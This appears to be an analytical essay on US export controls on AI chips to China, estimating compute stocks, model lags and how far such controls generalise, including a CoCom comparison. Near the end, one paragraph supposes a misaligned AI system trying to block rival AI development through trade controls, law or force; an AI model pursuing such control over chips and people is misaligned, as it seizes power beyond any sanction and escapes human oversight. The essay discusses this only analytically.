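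Much of China's other computing power is scattered. Smugglers often sell only a few hundred chips at a time, too few to train a large model. Zakaria adds that Nvidia would not repair a big cluster of smuggled chips.

Rented chips are more valuable for training than their share of the total suggests, because they include Nvidia's newest models and are often in large clusters. Excluding the older A100s and A800s, the H20s and the Chinese chips, China can use about 1.6 million H100e, made up of H800s, smuggled chips and rented chips, with rented chips providing nearly two thirds. If BIS strictly enforced the November rule, China would lose a little over a third of its total computing power, but a much larger share of what it needs for frontier training.

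### Two paths to 2030

On 2 December 2026 Rhodium Group published estimates of how the gap might change under two US policies. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, the US government enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its chip production.

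| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030 Chinese production matters about as much as American policy. The United States would have a fivefold lead whether it enforced its rules strictly and Chinese production grew quickly, or let China rent computing power freely and production grew slowly. Strict enforcement would reduce China's computing power from 20 to 6 per cent of America's if Chinese production grew slowly, and from 33 to 20 per cent if it grew quickly. The reduction is 13 or 14 percentage points either way, so success in Chinese chipmaking would not make enforcement pointless.

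Whether 2027 or 2030 matters more depends on how quickly one expects AI to advance. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, and that whoever has such systems first could gain a decisive lead. For them, the difference between seven and 12 times in 2027 is the most important number in the table. People who expect slower progress, as Jensen Huang does, have more reason to worry about 2030 and about whether strict controls would speed up Chinese production.

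Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the US government from committing to either. It also argues that even a policy of deals requires the US to stop smuggling and unregulated renting first. Beijing would have little reason to accept supervised access to American chips while its companies could still get them without supervision.

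## 2024 to 2026: how far the shortage held back Chinese AI models

The United States has received five to seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Many people first noticed how small the gap was in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day, according to CSIS.

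### A strong model from 2,048 chips

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed links that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

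V3 was cheap mainly because it is made up of small "expert" networks and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many.

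The drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange data constantly. On DeepSeek's cluster these exchanges would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. The engineers dealt with this in three ways:

- They had the chips compute on one batch of data while sending another.
- They sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers carried only 50 gigabytes a second, against 160 inside a server.
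- They did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of slower 16-bit ones. The H800 loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products, so they moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 elements.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's V3. Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can account for nearly all of the difference. With the rest of its engineering, DeepSeek got about as much useful work per hour from an H800 as Meta got from an H100.

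The $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, excludes earlier research and experiments. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the reported cost of the run. The estimate includes 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, but CSIS considers DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s credible.

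Many commentators took the release as proof that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the frontier with a small number of downgraded chips. CSIS attributes much of the success to the flaw in the 2022 rule that let the H800 through. On that view, V3 is weak evidence about the stricter rule of October 2023, which had barely begun to have an effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that money had never been his company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

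It is less clear that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, as some admirers concluded. Much of its engineering hid communication delays between servers. H100 clusters of the time commonly had server-to-server links of the same speed, so this work would have helped on unrestricted chips too. According to CSIS, American companies had already discovered some of the same methods but had not published them.

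### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek meant to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascends. That was the failed run after which it went back to Nvidia's chips.

It is harder to say which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released on 24 April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Huawei said its chips had done part of Flash's training, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia's, according to Baptista, a Reuters journalist. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* states that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the chips were Nvidia's most advanced and were in China, but Reuters could not learn how the official knew. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's technical report describes testing one of its methods on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.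 That test shows the method works on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

These accounts are compatible, because training has several stages. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks. In post-training, developers improve the resulting model, often by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones. Much of this work resembles serving users, which Ascends do fairly well. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia's chips and did some of Flash's post-training on Huawei's.

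A leaked transcript suggests the same. In it, Liang reportedly told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates that these chips could serve the company's users and handle much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

The best evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which suggests Huawei's Ascend 910B. The claim can be checked with Cunningham's assumptions:

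1. A 910B performs 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Huawei has reported using 30 per cent of its chips' capacity in a large training run, which would give about 10^19 operations per chip per day.
2. LongCat would then need about a million chip-days.
3. If failures and delays took up 40 per cent of the time, it would need 1.7 million.
4. On 50,000 chips, that is 34 days.

The run is therefore feasible, and Meituan says it finished without reverting to an earlier version of the model. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman thought that Chinese chips were too scattered among companies, and too prone to defects, for training at the frontier. Meituan has shown that one company can gather 50,000 of them and keep them working together. But by their specifications they equal only about 19,000 H100s, and LongCat performs about as well as cheaper American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the chips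 were 910Bs, TSMC may also have made many of the dies. LongCat is therefore better evidence of China's ability in software and networking than of its ability to make chips.

### How many months behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government institute that tests AI models, published the most detailed measurement of the lag in May 2026. CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

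probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated scores for 35 models from their results on 16 sets of tests. V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. Every 200 points on the scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as good as V4 Pro's.

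DeepSeek's own tests put V4 only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
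| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

V4 did worst on the tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which are not public. A company can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the outcome, but it committed to its choice of tests before seeing the results.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In a narrower comparison for 2026, it finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. But the average gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. When the leading models improve quickly, a lag of a few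 months can mean a large difference in ability.

Gaps measured in per cent look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It credited the narrowing to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. By October the gap was around 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures shrink when both sides approach full marks, as in the mathematics test above, which cannot measure the full extent of GPT-5.5's lead.

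Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, did well on broad tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own 35 tests, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19. But British and American government testers found it far behind leading American models at hacking. According to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models succeeded in 20.

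In September, the Associated Press still reported in the headline of *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China was closing the gap. By late November, forecasts were less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, and Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. A nine-month lag would still be well within Epoch AI's range since 2023. Measurements for 2026, which cover only released models, put the lag at four to eight months and do not yet show it growing.

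### Training runs, experiments and users

A chip shortage can limit the size of a company's largest training run, the number of experiments it does beforehand, or the service it gives its users.

China's largest training runs probably use only a small share of the chips available to it. Moonshot has not published how much text it trained K3 on, but if it used as much as LongCat was trained on, Cunningham estimates that pre-training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 9,000 H100s could do that in three months. China can use about 1.6 million H100e of chips well suited to training, so the run would have occupied less than 1 per cent of them. The shortage does not stop Chinese companies from training models of this size, though it may discourage them from trying much larger ones. It also makes Nvidia's chips hard to replace. Cunningham calculates that 50,000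 Huawei Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days to train K3, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s would need about five.

Experiments take far more computing power than the final run, which may account for a fifth or less of a model's total, according to Cunningham. Including experiments, K3 may therefore have needed the equivalent of 45,000 H100s for three months. A developer with too few chips can still complete the final run, but it has to test fewer designs at smaller scale and will discover later which ones work. This effect is probably larger than the first, but nobody can measure it because companies do not disclose which experiments they had to skip.

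The shortage is easiest to see in serving users, which takes still more chips. By Cunningham's estimate, DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most users chose V4 Flash, the smaller model, but only 3 to 5 trillion if all of them chose Pro. Its business customers alone need 3 to 10 trillion, so DeepSeek can supply them with Flash but perhaps not with Pro, unless it also uses other chips. Pro can cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which encourages customers to use Flash. Pro would cost more anyway because it is larger, and it is still cheap by American standards. CAISI found that it cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, in five of seven tests.

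Chinese AI companies use the same chips to serve users and to develop new models. Corvino estimates that they need about three quarters of their working capacity to run finished models, so a popular model can slow work on its successor. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that their access to compute is limited. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hold back a country's whole AI industry more easily than they can hold back a single training run, which fits the evidence from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

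### Why a fivefold shortage costs only months

The computing power needed for a given level of ability falls quickly. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that better methods make training three times as efficient each year, while the computing power that developers use grows 4.6 times. Together that is a 13.8-fold increase a year in effective compute. If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

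lag in years = ln R / ln 13.8.

The lag is longer if growth is slower. Chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would make the combined increase 7.5-fold.

| American lead in compute | Lag if effective compute grows 13.8 times a year | Lag if it grows 7.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 7 times | 9 months | 12 months |
| 12 times | 11 months | 15 months |
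| 17 times | 13 months | 17 months |

With the present lead of five to seven times, the formula gives a lag of seven to 12 months. The measured lag of four to eight months is somewhat shorter, but close enough that Chinese companies' ability to keep up needs little further explanation. Raising the lead from seven to 12 times, roughly what Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to achieve in 2027, would add only two or three months to the lag.

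The formula assumes that both countries learn of better methods at the same time and spend the same share of their compute on their best models, and either assumption could be wrong. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will be only three to six months behind despite a fivefold American lead in compute. It also notes that both countries divide their chips among many users. The leading American company's advantage over the leading Chinese one may therefore be smaller or larger than the national figure.

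Distillation could make the lag shorter than the formula predicts. It means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the developer worked solutions without using the computing power that went into finding them. DeepSeek did this with its own models when it used R1's answers to teach V3 to reason. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of V3's training total, though that excludes the computing power used to make R1. The same method works on a competitor's model if the competitor sells access to it.

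Some users reported that DeepSeek's model introduced itself as ChatGPT. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Analysts also credited the companies' efficiency. Heim, an AI compute researcher, expects that the gap between American and Chinese models "would be bigger" without distillation (quoted in SemiWiki), but how much bigger is unknown. American companies are now trying to block distillation while Washington tightens access to chips, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be unclear which of the two caused it.

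Chinese developers also save compute by learning from one another. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps V3's expert design with some changes, and LongCat and K3 have the same basic structure. When one company publishes a design that works, the others don't have to use compute to find it. American companies can read the same papers, so publication helps China catch up but not get ahead. China also has the people to use these methods. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's technical staff seem to have studied almost entirely at Chinese universities.

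### Money as well as chips

Chinese companies would probably have less compute even without export controls, because they invest less. Chan told the House Select Committee that Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud and internet companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Tao that he expects the gap to persist for some time, citing the cost of large training clusters.

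AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough division of the lag between lower spending and higher prices. It reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and tentatively estimates that the controls made compute 60 per cent more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that American companies could buy 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of this gap, the higher price accounts for ln 1.6 / ln 6.4, or 25 per cent, of the lag, which is one or two months out of four to eight.

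This is a minimum, because the controls also reduce what Chinese companies spend. At $27,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the applications to BIS would have cost about $92 billion. Even if only a third of those requests were serious, Chinese companies were ready to spend about $30 billion more on American chips than the two governments allowed. Investors also offered Moonshot more than the $3.5 billion it raised in its latest round. For companies like these, Liang's complaint about shipments is more convincing than Xiang's about cost, and the controls probably account for well over a quarter of the lag.

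## How far the case can be generalised

The controls have delayed Chinese chipmakers by years and Chinese AI developers by months. Whether another country could impose similar delays on a rival depends on how closely its position resembles that of the United States.

The United States started from a strong position. The few firms that dominate the hardest steps of chip production are all American or based in friendly countries. The most advanced chips also kept improving, so the ones China already had soon fell behind.

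Washington caused some of the problems itself. It listened to companies that wanted to keep selling, issued rules late and left gaps in them, gave BIS few staff to enforce them, and allowed chip sales in exchange for magnets. A more determined government could have avoided much of this, so export controls can probably achieve more than this case suggests. AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre. It thinks strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence in chips until 2035 to 2040. Those dates are judgements, but they suggest that the quality of enforcement could make a difference of five years or more.

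Other difficulties arose because the target was China. Few other countries could spend as much on a chip industry, order factories to buy domestic equipment, or retaliate by withholding rare-earth magnets. The same controls would probably work better against a smaller country.

### How long a control takes to bite

The 2025 blog post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argues that policy on chip production will come too late or achieve little. If AI transforms the world within a few years, new factories cannot be ready in time to affect who has the chips. If the change is gradual, chips will go to whoever can earn the most with them.

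Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, replied that the timing depends on what a government withholds. A developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 to produce a model with them, so a limit on finished chips should affect new models after one to two years. It should affect services for users sooner. Limits on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect. Grunewald thought that new limits on these machines imposed in 2025 would reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI systems around 2030. He expected the delay for limits on memory and chip-design software to fall in between.

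The Chinese case fits this order.

| What China lost | When | First plain effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2019 | In 2023 SMIC makes Huawei's phone chip at 7 nanometres; TSMC had made its predecessor at 5 | 4 years |
| TSMC dies for Huawei's AI chips | October 2024 | Huawei's stock runs out around mid-2026 | About 20 months |
| Legal imports of HBM | End of 2024 | In early 2026 Huawei sells an AI chip that probably has none | About 15 months |

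The delays have different causes. With dies and memory, the delay came from China's stockpiles, and a government can shorten that kind of delay by acting without warning. Withholding EUV machines took four years to have an effect because SMIC was still making 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and had no immediate use for them. Withholding a machine has little effect until the target is advanced enough to need it.

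The effect of limits on finished chips is harder to date. Each time Washington closed one route, Chinese companies turned to another, such as the H800, the H20, smuggling or renting. Grunewald's estimate of one to two years is therefore based mostly on how developers work, and there has not yet been a clean cutoff to test it. The strictest rules are also very recent. If he is right, the November 2026 limits on renting should not show up in new Chinese models until late 2027 or 2028.

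The post now carries a note saying that Grunewald's points should materially change its conclusion, since chip export controls are likely to matter even if chip production policy does not. Its author still objected that 2030 is late. If AI matches the best programmers around 2029, as some forecasters expect, the decisive years would pass before new limits on chipmaking machines had much effect. The objection is sound for machines that China has not yet bought, but not for EUV, which the Dutch withheld early enough for the shortage to matter now. Nobody could have shown in 2019 that large language models would make EUV so important, and a government that waits for such proof will usually be too late to use this kind of control.

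### When a ban works like a tax

The post also argues that banning a good usually amounts to taxing it. Western sanctions have not stopped Russia from selling oil, and smugglers will move chips as long as the profit is large enough. Another commenter, who works on chip export policy, replied that a leaky embargo can still do damage. Russia had to sell its oil for $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price in 2024 and 2025.

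Comparing export controls to a tax works well for finished chips. Smuggled chips cost one and a half to two times the normal price, which is like a tax of 50 to 100 per cent. The tax is larger for HBM, which is harder to get. The comparison doesn't fit EUV machines, because in seven years nobody has publicly shown that China obtained a complete one at any price.

Grunewald made a similar point about oil, which has never had a supplier with ASML's complete control of a market. An EUV machine is also far harder to smuggle than a chip. Withholding the goods that are easiest to control therefore takes the longest to have an effect, so a government that wants controls that work quickly and are hard to evade needs to restrict both chips and machines, starting with the machines years earlier.

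Cheap electricity, which the post expects to help China, can offset little of the tax. An H100 and its share of the cooling use about one kilowatt. Over four years they use 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $2,800 at 8 cents each. A smuggler's markup of 50 per cent on a $34,000 chip is $17,000, so even free electricity would offset only a sixth of it.

### What 100,000 H100s could train

Absolute denial, which sets a fixed limit on a country's compute, is much harder than relative denial. Suppose the limit were 100,000 H100e, and the country used all of it for one training run of 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. With 16-bit numbers, the run would perform

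100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates the training compute of several American models, though it calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* puts the training compute of the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, a figure that probably applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly to GPT-5.5. It projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028.

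| Model | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 day |
| Kimi K3 (2026), pre-training | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 44 days |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1 year |
| Projected for 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 16 years |

A country held to this limit could have trained any of the 2025 models in the table if it had the necessary skill and ran its experiments on other chips or at another time, but it could not have kept up with the leaders of 2026.

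The American controls came nowhere near limiting China to 100,000 H100e. At the end of 2025, each of the country's four sources of compute supplied more than 400,000 H100e, so closing any three of them completely would still have left it well above that limit.

A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive with time. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, then in ln 4.2 / ln 3 = 1.3 years, 3.1 × 10^26 operations will achieve what 1.3 × 10^27 achieve today. By the same calculation, the country would need 3.8 years to match the model projected for 2028. It would fall further behind the leader every year but still end up with better models than anyone has today. To keep the country's abilities constant, whoever imposes the limit would have to cut it by two thirds each year.

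Legal thresholds have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Model counts* finds that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. If current trends continue, about 30 notable models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The same forecast can count as success under one kind of denial and failure under the other. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. The whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI had 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at probably fewer than 4 million. Huawei could therefore make at least three times as much in one year as those three companies had at the end of 2025.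 If the aim was to keep China below that level, the controls would have failed.

The same output could still count as a success in terms of relative denial. About 12 million H100e were sold worldwide in 2025. If yearly sales kept growing 2.5-fold, they would pass a billion in 2030, and Huawei's share would be 1 to 1.5 per cent. Such growth is unlikely to last that long. If sales grew by 50 per cent a year instead, they would reach about 91 million in 2030, and Huawei's share would be 13 to 20 per cent. Much of the outcome therefore depends on how fast the leader builds, which export controls do not determine.

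A country can also reduce the effect of relative denial by pooling its chips. AI Futures Project imagines China putting 10 per cent of the world's compute into a single national project while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. That company would then have only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese project, whereas the United States as a whole has five times as much as China. If a fivefold lead puts China seven months behind, this smaller lead would put it two to three months behind at the same rate of progress. So far China's chips are scattered among competing companies, but Beijing could decide to pool them, and no export rule could prevent it from doing so.

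### The Soviet precedent

The closest earlier case is CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to coordinate limits on exports of technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. It lasted 45 years. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in many computer technologies, according to a National Research Council study described in Reppert's *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports* (1988). The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cites Western experts who thought the lag could be longer.

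The Soviet Union's lag in computing was smaller at first. Goodman (1979) notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that its first modern digital computer ran in 1951, two years after the first British one. The gap widened when computers became a mass product. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories took about 15 years to make perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its successor. In the late 1960s Moscow decided to copy IBM's System/360, in production since 1965. The first copies, called Ryad, were in production by 1973, but the largest of the original models followed only in 1977.

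The embargo may have had little to do with this. Goodman describes a Soviet system that rewarded factories for the number of processors they made, so they had little reason to care whether customers could use them. Repairs that took hours or days in America could take a year. The state kept its specialists from travelling, which limited what they learned from the West, and for years the armed forces did not press for better machines. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that Soviet organisations bid against one another for smuggled equipment, so a truck factory, arms plants and the state tourism agency could all be after the same IBM computer.

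Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, concluded that the effects of such internal obstacles "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo". Galeev and Sastry think CoCom essentially worked, although they call its results mixed and its enforcement leaky. The long lag does not show which view is correct, because a weak industry under an embargo would have fallen behind in either case.

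Gustafson also found that the Soviet industries with the strongest domestic skills learned the most from foreign technology. He thought controls were most justified there, though they might only delay progress. China's chip and AI industries are much more like those industries than like Soviet computing. SMIC made a 7-nanometre process work with the machines it could get, and DeepSeek made good use of the H800. The US controls therefore probably account for a larger share of China's lag than CoCom did of the Soviet lag, even though China's lag is much shorter. A country that imposes such controls is unlikely to see a gap as large as the Soviet one unless its target is also badly organised.

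CoCom practised relative denial too. According to *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), it lifted its restrictions on a computer technology after an average of five years. By then ordinary computers were hard to control anyway. The National Research Council called products that many firms made cheaply and in large numbers "effectively uncontrollable", and the National Academies noted that a growing number of countries outside CoCom were making them.

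AI chips are already small, easy to carry and sold by the million. They differ from the computers of the 1980s mainly in that so few companies make them, and China is working to change that. If Huawei one day has chips to spare for export, a third country could buy them, making it much harder for Washington to deny that country compute. Any later controls would then be harder to impose than those on China, even though China was the most difficult target.

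### Other deniers

A coalition that included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could improve on the American campaign if its members acted on the same day. Acting together in October 2022 would have kept Chinese factories from stocking up on Japanese and Dutch machines after the American rule. CoCom's record suggests that agreeing on a list is not enough, since only one of its 17 members, the United States, controlled what buyers did with the goods afterwards.

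The coalition's task would change if it also wanted to slow its own AI development. Rhodium Group describes an argument made by Anthropic and its allies that the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. Relative denial works largely because the leader keeps building. If the leader stopped, every chip that China made or smuggled would narrow the gap, and the coalition would need a firm limit on Chinese compute, which the American controls never came close to achieving. Those controls were imposed on an unwilling target, so they are poor evidence of how an agreement that China joined, with inspections, would work.

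A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might also want to stop people from building rivals. It would need absolute denial, because a rival could threaten it without being the best in the world. The Chinese case suggests that the system would gain little more than time if it could act only through trade and law, for example by influencing what governments allow companies to sell. Trade controls do not remove existing chips, older factories or engineers. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was 200 times the 100,000 H100e in the example above, and much of it will stay useful for years. Such a system might enforce its rules better than BIS does, but stricter checks on new sales would still not affect what people already had.

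A denier could reach all of these things by using force or by controlling the territory where the chips and factories stood. The American campaign did not test this, so we cannot infer from its leaks that people could keep building under such conditions, or from its successes that force would work.

China's case offers some evidence of how hard it is to replace a lost part of the supply chain. Even with its money, its engineers and access to most of the world's other suppliers, China will probably have needed at least ten years to build its own substitute for the EUV machine it never received. People who had lost the factories in Taiwan or the Netherlands as well would have fewer resources.
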